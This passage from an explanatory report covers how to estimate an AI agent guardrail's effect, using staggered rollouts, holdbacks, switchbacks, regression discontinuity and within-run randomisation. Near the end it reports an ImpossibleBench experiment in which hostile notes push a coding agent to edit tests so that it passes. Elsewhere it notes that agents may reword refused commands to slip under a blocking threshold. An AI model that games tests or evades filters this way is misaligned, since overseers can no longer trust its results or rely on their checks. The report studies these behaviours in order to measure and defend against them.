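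St. Clair and colleagues also got their best results for the erratic schools by matching on both earlier scores and demographics. This seems to contradict the warning against picking Enterprise customers whose earlier rate matched Team's. The advice probably differs because the customers' earlier records are noisier. Several years of test scores or water bills give a much better idea of what is normal for a school or household than twelve weeks of rare incidents give for a customer account.

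Having far more data on each user, as technology companies do, doesn't guarantee a better estimate. In *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2019) examined 15 advertising experiments at Facebook with 500 million observations. Statistical methods that compared people who saw an advert with similar people who didn't often failed to reproduce the experimental results, even with detailed data on users' behaviour. These methods did not use the timing of a change, so the finding applies more to comparisons between customers who chose a guardrail and those who didn't than to staggered rollouts.

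Agreement among quasi-experiments does not prove that their estimates are right. *The Effect of Medicaid on Crime*, by Finkelstein, Miller and Baicker, used Oregon's Medicaid lottery to test whether health insurance reduces crime. It found no significant effect on criminal charges or convictions, and its confidence intervals ruled out most of the reductions that earlier quasi-experiments had estimated. Those studies covered other people and places, so Medicaid may have reduced crime there but not in Oregon. Even so, the trial makes their estimates harder to generalise.

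### Imaginary gun laws

Researchers can also test a design by inventing a policy whose effect they know. Schell, Griffin and Morral did this at the RAND Corporation in *Evaluating Methods to Estimate the Effect of State Laws on Firearm Deaths* (2018), using gun deaths in the 50 states from 1979 to 2014. They pretended that 3, 15 or 35 randomly chosen states had passed a law, much as Bertrand and colleagues had done with wages. In some runs the law had no effect, and in others they altered the death counts so that it would raise or lower national gun deaths by 1,000 a year, about 3%, if every state adopted it.

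Schell and colleagues then analysed the data in more than 100 ways. When the laws had no effect, the standard difference-in-differences regression, weighted by population, still found a significant effect 62% of the time. Clustering the standard errors by state reduced this to 20%, four times the intended 5%. The table shows results for laws that took full effect at once. To make the detection rates comparable, they corrected every method so that its actual false positive rate was 5%.

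| Method | False positives, 3 states | False positives, 35 states | Real effects detected, 3 states | Real effects detected, 35 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences, weighted by population, clustered | 29% | 16% | 6% | 13% |
| Difference-in-differences, unweighted, clustered | 18% | 7% | 6% | 26% |
| Difference-in-differences for counts (negative binomial), clustered | 19% | 7% | 7% | 24% |
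| RAND's preferred model | 4% | 4% | 8% | 50% |

The preferred model is a negative binomial regression that predicts each state's deaths from its rate in the previous year, the national level that year, and whether the law has just taken effect. The law variable equals 1 only in the year the law takes effect and 0 afterwards. Schell and colleagues call this change coding.

This coding matters because, from the second year on, the previous year's rate already includes the law's effect. Suppose a law permanently lowers a state's rate by 10, and the model carries nine-tenths of last year's rate forward. After the first year, 9 of that reduction is carried forward, which leaves only 1 to be attributed to the law variable. If the variable is coded as 1 in every year the law is in force, the estimated reduction is therefore closer to 1 than to 10. In the simulations, models with this mistake estimated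 as little as 13% of the true effect.

When Schell and colleagues clustered the preferred model's standard errors as a further correction, its false positive rate with three states rose from 4% to 23%.

Even the preferred model detected a real effect only 21% of the time, averaged over all the conditions, including laws that took five years to work fully. When a study has so little power, a significant result may also have the wrong sign. With three states and a five-year phase-in, this was true of 18% of the preferred model's significant results and up to 37% of other models'.

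The same can happen with a guardrail. Suppose it reduces harm by 10%, and the guarded plan and the comparison plan each had 30 incidents in the earlier period. If incidents are independent, the standard error of the log rate ratio is about 0.37, while the true effect is only −0.105. The estimate would show a significant reduction about 4.7% of the time and a significant increase about 1.2% of the time, so roughly one in five significant results would wrongly indicate that the guardrail had increased harm.

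Schell and colleagues recommend Bayesian methods, which combine the data with a stated prior belief about the likely size of the effect and give a range of probable effects. They later used these methods to study real gun laws in *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* (Schell, Smart and colleagues, 2024). But they warn that the estimate for a law in fewer than three states would be little more than the prior belief. A company with three severe incidents before a guardrail and none afterwards would have much the same problem.

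These simulations are also an easier test than real evaluations, because they assigned the simulated laws at random. A model that did well in them could still be biased when the change is a response to bad results, such as a law passed because of a bad year or a guardrail added because of a bad week.

### Small states and small accounts

Gun death rates tend to vary most from year to year in states with small populations, because a few deaths change the rate a lot. This problem is more extreme for customer accounts. An account with 500 sessions and one destructive action has a rate of 20 per 10,000, five times Team's average. If it has no incidents in the next period, its rate falls by 100%, whether or not it had the guardrail.

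Analysts have to decide how much weight to give such an account. If every account counts equally, small accounts contribute most of the noise. In RAND's unweighted regressions, one death in Wyoming had nearly 100 times as much influence as one in California. Weighting by size avoids this, but then a few large units dominate the estimate and the usual formula understates its uncertainty, which is probably why weighting raised the false positive rate in the table. A company would have the same problem if one customer ran a third of all its sessions.

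A count model handles this better because it allows for more variation in a small account's rate than in a large one's. It can also include the many accounts with no incidents. RAND did not have to deal with zero counts because every state had at least one gun death every year.

Companies should not simply copy RAND's preferred model. It worked well partly because a state's gun death rate closely follows its rate in the previous year, and Schell and colleagues expect it to do worse when that relationship is weaker. A weekly count of rare incidents is probably much less closely related to the previous week's count. The model is also very sensitive to the date the policy takes effect, so analysts would need to specify the phase-in carefully for a guardrail that reaches users gradually.

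### Searching for a good result

Each analysis requires a specification, which is the full set of choices about the data, the comparison group and the model. *Justify your model*, by Schell, Morral and colleagues, lists seven published estimates of how laws allowing people to carry concealed guns affect murder. The estimates range from a 5% fall to a 7% rise, although the studies used similar or identical data. Two come from the same 2008 study, which found a 1% rise that could have been chance with one way of accounting for differences between states, and a statistically significant 6% rise with another.

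Even honest analysts can exploit this freedom. They may try several reasonable specifications, choose the one whose result makes sense to them, and later remember good reasons for the choice. Schell and colleagues estimate that a typical method in gun research gives a false positive about one time in six. If a company used such a method separately on five plans with a useless guardrail, it would have a 60% chance of finding at least one significant effect (1 − (5/6)⁵). With a method that had the correct false positive rate of 5%, the chance would still be 23%.

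Analysts using synthetic controls can still search for a result, even though a computer picks the weights, because they decide which earlier outcomes and characteristics the computer should match. Ferman, Pinto and Possebom (2020), in *Cherry Picking with Synthetic Controls*, found that this choice alone gives researchers significant room to search when the record before the change is as short as it usually is. The problem shrinks as the record gets longer if researchers keep to certain kinds of specification, but analysts with 12 weeks of comparable logs can't rely on that.

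**An analysis plan written in advance** removes much of the analyst's freedom. Fretheim and colleagues wrote a protocol, fixed the transition periods before the analysis, and covered the results in the trial reports with Post-it notes until they had finished. They also reported departures from the protocol. The blinding can't have been complete, because Fretheim had led one of the eight trials.

A plan for evaluating a guardrail should specify in advance the definition of harm, the grader, the denominator, the comparison group, the excluded weeks and the main statistical model. One way to draft it is to describe the randomised trial the company would have liked to run and copy each part as closely as the logs allow. *Statistical methods to estimate the impact of gun policy on gun violence* (2024) applies this approach, called policy trial emulation, to laws that states adopted at different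 times. The plan is less useful if its writers have already seen on a dashboard that incidents fell.

**Reporting every specification** lets readers see whether the conclusion depends on one of them. Schell and colleagues object that if 100 models all understate their uncertainty, their agreement makes a false result look reliable. They would rather choose the best model by simulation and keep alternatives only where nobody can tell which is better. A company can combine the two approaches by testing candidate specifications on logs from before the guardrail, discarding those that produce too many false positives, and reporting the results of all the others, including any that show no benefit.

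Analysts independent of the guardrail's owners have less reason to prefer a favourable result. They need the raw sessions, because owners who supply a cleaned dataset have already made some of the analytical choices. A single exclusion rule can decide the result, as it did in Microsoft's study of reopened security incidents. Independent analysts can still disagree about method, as the outside researchers who produced the conflicting estimates for gun laws did.

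### From schools and states to agents

A comparison group should also help in studies of agents, since an unexplained change like the one in the diabetes trial is at least as likely in software that engineers update every few weeks. The distrust of erratic earlier trends should carry over too, because Team's weekly count of 20 destructive actions is much noisier than the average test score of a large school.

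Studies of agent logs also need a measure that stays stable over time. Sims and colleagues dropped eight of the 19 English trials that had seemed suitable because the government reformed the exams during the period. Exam reforms are rare and public, whereas an agent's grader, log format or model can change within a month, sometimes without an announcement. A method that works with four years of comparable exam scores may therefore not have an equivalent period of comparable agent logs.

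Agent logs have one advantage over state statistics because a busy agent produces new sessions every hour, whereas RAND already had a complete count of American gun deaths and could not collect more. The extra sessions help with common outcomes, such as refused calls or moderate alerts, but much less with rare harm.

Companies can also rerun these tests on their own data. To imitate RAND's test, analysts take logs from before the guardrail, pretend that randomly chosen accounts or products received it on random dates, and count how often their method finds an effect. They can then plant a real effect by deleting each incident after the pretend start date in the chosen accounts with probability one-half, and count how often the method detects the halving. This would show whether the method works on the company's own mixture of tiny accounts, correlated weeks and zeros.

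Testing these designs for bias requires a randomised experiment. A company that has randomised an earlier guardrail or setting can discard the control group, estimate the effect by comparing the treated users with some other group, and check that estimate against the experiment's result. If the quasi-experimental estimate is a 40% fall in harm and the experimental estimate is 15%, a quasi-experimental estimate of 36% for the next guardrail deserves little trust. A close match would be encouraging, but mainly for guardrails that the company introduces in the same way to the same kinds of users.

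## How should a rollout be arranged so that its effect can be estimated?

A guardrail's effect is hard to estimate when a company releases it to everyone at once, or to whoever asks for it. The company can avoid much of this difficulty by planning, before release, who gets the guardrail and when. Its options range from running the guardrail silently, which changes nothing for users, to switching it on and off for everyone.

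### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, a guardrail evaluates every action but never blocks one, and the log records what it would have done. Anthropic used this method to test new classifiers that guard against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that in a month of live traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system would have refused 0.05% of queries. Its first check, which uses little compute, passed about 5.5% of traffic to a slower second check. Figures like these help a company predict how often a guardrail will interrupt users and how much it will cost to run. People have to read the flagged sessions to learn how many of the refusals would have been correct.

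Shadow mode also catches mistakes before they affect anyone. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes a detector for plausible but false output in a small agent system that Wu runs. On its first shadow run, the detector mistook a star-rating field in about ten sources for filler text, an error that would have recurred daily. Wu fixed it the same day, and the detector then flagged nothing for 26 days. Wu next let its verdicts affect quality scores and trigger alerts. It flagged nothing in the 12 days observed after that change, so nobody could calculate what share of its live flags were correct.

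The switch to live mode nearly failed twice. Wu discovered just in time that the program that launched the detector never read the setting that turned live mode on. Then, on the first live day, the verdicts reached the scoring step too late to change any scores. An analyst who relies on a guardrail's official launch date could similarly count unprotected sessions as protected. Planting a harmless test action that the guardrail should block would reveal the problem.

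A guardrail in shadow mode never refuses anything, so its logs can't show what an agent does after a refusal. A run can quickly depart from its log when something changes partway through. In *The Replay Gap* (2026), switching an agent to a different model during a coding task changed 61% to 94% of its later actions, much more than restarting the same model at the same point did. A refusal may disturb a run less than a new model does, but the agent still has to respond to it, and the log doesn't contain that response.

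Users respond to changes too. In *When Both Sides Adapt*, Hannah Li (2026) gives an invented example of two models that draft emails. The stronger model is at least as good as the other on every kind of request, but users bring it harder work because its drafts are so good. As a result, it succeeds 81% of the time overall, compared with 87% for the weaker model. A live experiment would therefore favour the weaker model, even though a test on a fixed set of requests would favour the stronger one. Similarly, shadow mode tests a guardrail on the work users do without it, while a live rollout includes any riskier work they take on because of it. Li recommends reporting the mix of requests and the results for each kind of task, as well as the average.

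### Comparing actions just above and below a blocking threshold

Some guardrails give each action a risk score and block those above a threshold. Actions that score just above the threshold are nearly the same as those just below it, but the guardrail blocks only the first group. If later outcomes change abruptly at the threshold, the blocking is the likely cause. This design, called a regression discontinuity, withholds no protection because the company leaves the guardrail as it is.

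Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, used regression discontinuity to study moderation on Facebook. A classifier scores comments for threats and incitement to violence. Facebook hides a comment from the default view if its score is above one threshold, and deletes it and warns the author if the score is above a higher one. The study covers 412 million public comments in English by 1.3 million adult American users, from June to August 2022. For each user, the researchers took the first comment that scored within 0.05 of a threshold, on a scale from 0 to 1, and counted what the user did afterwards. They did the same for each discussion thread.

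The score does not fully determine what happens, since users can report a comment below the threshold and other systems can spare one above it. The researchers therefore calculated

effect of deletion = (jump in the outcome at the threshold) / (jump in the probability of deletion)

For example, if crossing the threshold raised the chance of deletion from 20% to 70% and lowered later violations by 0.05 per user, the effect of a deletion would be −0.05 / 0.5 = −0.1.

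| After a deletion | Average just below the threshold | Estimated change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-time offender: comments hidden or deleted in the next 7 days | 0.23 | −0.12 | −0.15 to −0.08 |
| First-time offender: comments in the next 7 days | 13 | −4.6 | −6.0 to −3.1 |
| Thread with 20 or fewer comments: later comments hidden or deleted | 1.5 | −0.95 | −1.59 to −0.30 |
| Thread with 20 or fewer comments: later comments | 27.7 | −13.2 | −21.2 to −5.1 |

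Over 28 days, the fall in violations by first-time offenders persisted, but the fall in commenting shrank until it could have been due to chance. In short threads, other people also broke the rules less often after a deletion. There was no clear effect in longer threads or from hiding comments. As a placebo test, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues ran the same analysis on behaviour before the scored comment and found no significant differences.

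Part of the early improvement came from people commenting less. In the first week, recorded violations by first-time offenders fell by about half and comments by about a third, so violations per comment fell by only about a quarter. The violations were also recorded by Facebook's own enforcement, so if warned users learned to phrase threats in ways the classifier missed, their behaviour would appear to have improved.

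The Facebook results apply only to comments near a threshold, and they compare deletion with hiding, because Facebook had already hidden most comments just below the deletion threshold. Analysts studying an agent guardrail could compare sessions in which a call scored just above or just below its threshold, but their results would also apply only to borderline calls, and the worst calls probably score far above the threshold. An agent might also reword a refused command until it scored below the threshold, so analysts should use only the first borderline call in each session. If harm occurs in only 1 session in 10,000, few companies would have enough borderline calls to detect an effect.

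### Drawing lots for the order of a rollout

Many companies release features in stages so that a fault reaches few users at first. Randomizing the order in which users receive a feature turns a staged release into an experiment, and the only disadvantage to users is that some wait longer than others.

Suppose the company in the worked example divides Team's customers into eight equal groups, keeping each organisation's accounts together. At the start of each week for eight weeks, one more randomly chosen group gets the guardrail. Suppose also that each group would have 2 destructive actions a week without the guardrail (3.2 per 10,000 sessions), and that the guardrail halves this number.

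| Rollout week | Groups with guardrail | Groups waiting | Expected destructive actions, with guardrail | Expected destructive actions, waiting | Share of the study's information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 14 | 7% |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 12 | 12% |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 10 | 16% |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 19% |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 19% |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 17% |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 11% |
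| 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0% |

In week 3, analysts divide the incident rate in the three groups that have the guardrail by the rate in the five that are still waiting. A holiday or a logging change that affects all eight groups by the same proportion cancels out of this ratio. They then take a weighted average of the weekly log ratios. A week with *a* incidents with the guardrail and *b* without it gets a weight of *ab* / (*a* + *b*), because the variance of its log ratio is about 1/*a* + 1/*b*. The middle weeks get the most weight because neither side has very few incidents. Week 8 adds nothing to the estimate because all eight groups have the guardrail by then.

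If incidents are independent and the groups are equally risky, an estimated fall of 50% would have a 95% interval of roughly 16% to 70%, and the study would have about a 75% chance of finding a significant effect. Eight groups can easily differ in risk by chance, so analysts should also adjust for each group's earlier record, using an estimator designed for staggered rollouts.

A random rollout order also allows a test that works even when weeks are correlated and counts are overdispersed. If the guardrail had no effect on anyone, each group would have had the same weekly counts in any order, so analysts can recalculate the estimate for all 40,320 possible orders of eight groups. The p-value is the share of orders that give an estimate at least as large as the real one. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) describes a test with the same logic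 for a different design.

The company should keep the model version fixed for the eight weeks. If it has to update the model, it should update all eight groups at the same time. The weekly comparisons would still be fair, though the estimate would average the guardrail's effect over two models. If the update reached the groups in the same order as the guardrail, the company could not separate the update's effect from the guardrail's.

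The rollout leaves groups unprotected for a total of 28 group-weeks, which means about 28 more destructive actions than if everyone were protected from week 1. A company that would have staged the release anyway adds no expected harm by choosing the order at random. The design fails if sales staff move important customers ahead of others. It also underestimates the guardrail's effect if the guardrail protects files that waiting groups share, or if customers postpone risky work until their turn comes.

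### What an emergency launch costs

Suppose an agent deletes a customer's live database and the company gives the guardrail to everyone at the start of week 3. Only the first two weekly comparisons remain, with about 3 destructive actions in guarded groups and 26 in waiting ones. They hold less than a fifth of the information in the full study. An estimated fall of 50% would have an interval from a fall of about 85% to a rise of about 67%. The test based on random order also becomes weaker, because only the first two groups drawn matter. That leaves 56 possible draws, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/56, or 0.018.

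The company also loses the chance to see whether the effect fades. In the full rollout, the first group would have had the guardrail for seven weeks while another group was still waiting. The emergency launch shortens that comparison to two weeks. If the launch followed an unusually bad week in the waiting groups, ending the study then exaggerates the guardrail's benefit. From week 3 onward, analysts can only compare results before and after a launch prompted by an accident, so they may mistake regression to the mean for an effect of the guardrail.

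Either of two precautions would save most of the study. The company could immediately give everyone a narrow rule against deleting live databases and continue the random rollout for the rest of the guardrail. Or it could keep one of the eight groups, chosen at random, waiting until the end of week 7. This second option would preserve about 73% of the information, because even a small unguarded group provides a comparison every week.

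### Holding back a small random group

In a holdback, the company applies that idea from the start, giving the guardrail to nearly everyone and withholding it from a few randomly chosen customers for a fixed time. If Team held back 10% of its customers for 12 weeks and the guardrail halved the rate of destructive actions, Team would expect about 19 destructive actions in the holdback and 86 among everyone else. It would have a nearly 80% chance of detecting the effect, slightly better than with the eight-week rollout. The holdback would allow about 10 extra destructive actions, compared with 28 for the rollout. But those 10 would all fall on the same tenth of customers, and with fewer customers in the unguarded group, a spike in destructive actions at one of them could distort the result more.

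Critics object that the company knowingly leaves people exposed. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues raise the same problem with moderation experiments, where leaving some users unmoderated means leaving up content that may harm others. They add that malicious users could exploit the lack of moderation. Zhao and colleagues note that any live trial of an agent exposes users to the risk being assessed. Asking customers for consent only partly answers the objection, because an unguarded agent can also destroy data belonging to people who never agreed to take part.

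A holdback is justified because nobody yet knows whether the guardrail helps. The guardrail might block legitimate work, push agents towards more dangerous routes or encourage users to stop checking. If it is useless but the company believes it works, every customer stays exposed. Customers in the holdback also keep whatever checks they had before.

The argument for a holdback is strong for frequent, recoverable harm but weak for catastrophic harm. Team had three severe incidents in 600,000 sessions, so the expected number in a 10% holdback over 12 weeks is 0.3. The company would be exposing people to the risk of catastrophic harm in an experiment too small to show whether the guardrail prevents it. It would do better to block irreversible actions for everyone and hold back only the rest of the guardrail.

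In the holdback, the guardrail can run in shadow mode, logging the first action it would have blocked in each session without blocking it. Analysts can then compare these sessions with guarded sessions in which the guardrail did block something, to estimate its effect in the sessions where it acts. This assumes that having the guardrail doesn't change which sessions reach a first block, so analysts should check that the share of such sessions is similar in both groups.

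### Switching the guardrail on and off

Comparing random groups works poorly when everyone's agents share the same code, databases or memory, because agents in one group can affect those in the other. In a switchback experiment, the company avoids this problem by tossing a coin at set times to decide whether everyone has the guardrail until the next toss. Bojinov and colleagues give the example of a ride-hailing company testing a new pricing method. Changing fares for some drivers would affect the others, so the company switches the method on or off for an entire city.

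The main difficulty is carry-over, in which one period's setting affects outcomes in the next. A database that the guardrail saved on Monday still exists on Tuesday, and a script that an unguarded agent corrupted on Tuesday may cause failures on Wednesday. Bojinov and colleagues assume that such effects last at most a known length of time. Their estimator uses only periods in which the setting has stayed the same long enough to outlast the carry-over. They prove that tossing a fair coin to choose the setting about once per carry-over length, with the first and last blocks twice as long, minimises the worst possible error. Tossing more often leaves few usable periods, while tossing less often gives too few independent comparisons.

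Underestimating how long carry-over lasts is worse than overestimating it. In one simulation, carry-over lasted two periods and the true effect was 3. Analysts who assumed one period would get an estimate of 2.0 on average. Those who assumed three would get the right answer on average, with a variance about 50% higher.

*Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022) recommends discarding the observations just after each switch when carry-over fades gradually. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) provides a check on the assumed length of carry-over, but the test gives only a lower limit on how long it lasts. *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (2024) identifies other changes made during the experiment as another source of bias, so the company should avoid starting a second trial on the same users.

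A switchback that alternates every few days would measure the direct effect of blocking but miss most of the change in users' checking habits, because this carry-over may take weeks to develop. Users who don't know the schedule may rely on the guardrail when it is off, and users who know it may save risky work for days when it is on. Over 12 weeks, Team would spend about six without the guardrail and have about 48 extra destructive actions. A switchback is therefore better suited to a milder guardrail, such as a warning about suspicious files, than to one that prevents data loss.

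### Randomising decisions within a run

*Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) randomises within a run, at individual decisions. Each time an agent reaches a decision of a chosen kind, such as proposing a tool call, a random draw determines whether a guardrail intervenes. One run can therefore contain several small experiments, and the results can show which decisions are worth reviewing.

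A review can change everything the agent does afterwards, so its effect depends on what happens to later calls. Sawarni and colleagues define three estimands and illustrate them with a customer-service agent that proposes to cancel an order.

- **Randomised continuation** is the effect of reviewing this cancellation when a coin toss still decides whether to review each later call.
- **No-treatment continuation** is the effect of reviewing this cancellation when nobody reviews any later call. It may be larger, because no later review can catch the same mistake.
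- **Policy gain** is the effect of reviewing every cancellation and nothing else, compared with never reviewing anything. It isn't simply the sum of the effects of individual reviews, because reviewing one call changes which calls come next.

For the first estimand, the researchers train a model to predict the outcome from the run so far, with and without a review. They then correct the prediction using what happened. Let m₁ and m₀ be the predicted outcomes with and without a review, Y the actual outcome, and A equal 1 if a review took place and 0 if not. With a fair coin, each decision's score is

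m₁ − m₀ + 2A(Y − m₁) − 2(1 − A)(Y − m₀)

Suppose the model predicts a 60% chance of success with a review and 50% without one, and a reviewed run succeeds. The score is 0.1 + 2 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.9. A single score is very noisy, but the average is correct even if the predictions are poor, because the researchers know the exact chance of a review.

The other two estimands are harder because few runs follow the required pattern. If nine decisions remain, the chance that the coin rules out a review at all nine is 1 in 512. The researchers instead use g-estimation, which assumes that a review's effect is a simple function of recorded features, such as the tool, earlier errors and progress on the task. They use that function to subtract the effects of later reviews that the policy would not have made, and to add the effects of reviews that it would have made but that did not happen. This method uses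 every run, but its estimates can be wrong if the assumed function is wrong.

One of the three benchmarks used to test the approach was τ-bench Retail, in which an agent serves simulated shop customers and a stronger model, GPT-6 Luna, reviews a random half of the agent's proposed tool calls. When the agent ran GPT-5 nano, reviewing either lookups or changes to records helped it complete more tasks. The effect was clear for cancelling orders but uncertain for changing payments. For Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing lookups had almost no effect on average, although reviewing lookups of account details helped.

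The researchers also checked the policy gains directly for GPT-5 nano by running nine review policies 456 times each. The model-based estimates came from 2,280 randomised runs. Both methods gave a positive estimated gain for all nine policies, and the direct estimate fell within the model-based 95% interval for eight of them.

ToolSandbox simulates a phone and scores how well the agent meets the requirements of each task. For GPT-5 nano, reviewing a call to a time or calculation tool raised the score by an estimated 1.8 points (interval −0.2 to 3.8). For the one tool that builds a timestamp from a date and time, the estimated gain was 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6). A company could save money by reviewing only calls to that tool, but it should confirm the result first, because the study examined 49 groups of calls, and two or three of their intervals would be expected to exclude zero even if reviews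 did nothing.

The ImpossibleBench experiment tested attacks instead of reviews. An agent running Qwen3.5 Flash tried to solve coding problems, some with tests that contradicted each other. After a failed submission, it received either a neutral note or a hostile one that encouraged it to break the rules by editing the tests. The analysis covers 1,218 runs, and a positive effect means more violations.

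| When the hostile note arrived | Increase in violations, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| After the first failed attempt | 3.3 | 0.6 to 6.1 |
| After the fifth, with one attempt left | 9.4 | 2.9 to 15.9 |
| Fewer than half of the tests passing | 0.3 | −1.7 to 2.2 |
| At least 80% of the tests passing, but not all | 5.7 | 2.3 to 9.2 |

The agent seems most vulnerable when it has nearly succeeded, so a guardrail against hostile messages would probably be most useful then. The evidence about the number of attempts left is weaker because those two intervals overlap.

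All three experiments used benchmarks and fairly small models, so they don't measure how a guardrail performs in a live product. The first two measured task performance, which is a poor measure of harm. In a live product, a company could randomly assign moderately risky calls to an extra review while always blocking the worst ones. Every customer would then have the same partly reviewed agent, so none would go entirely without the review, but the experiment couldn't show how people change their behaviour when a product gains a guardrail. Estimating that effect requires giving the guardrail to only some customers.
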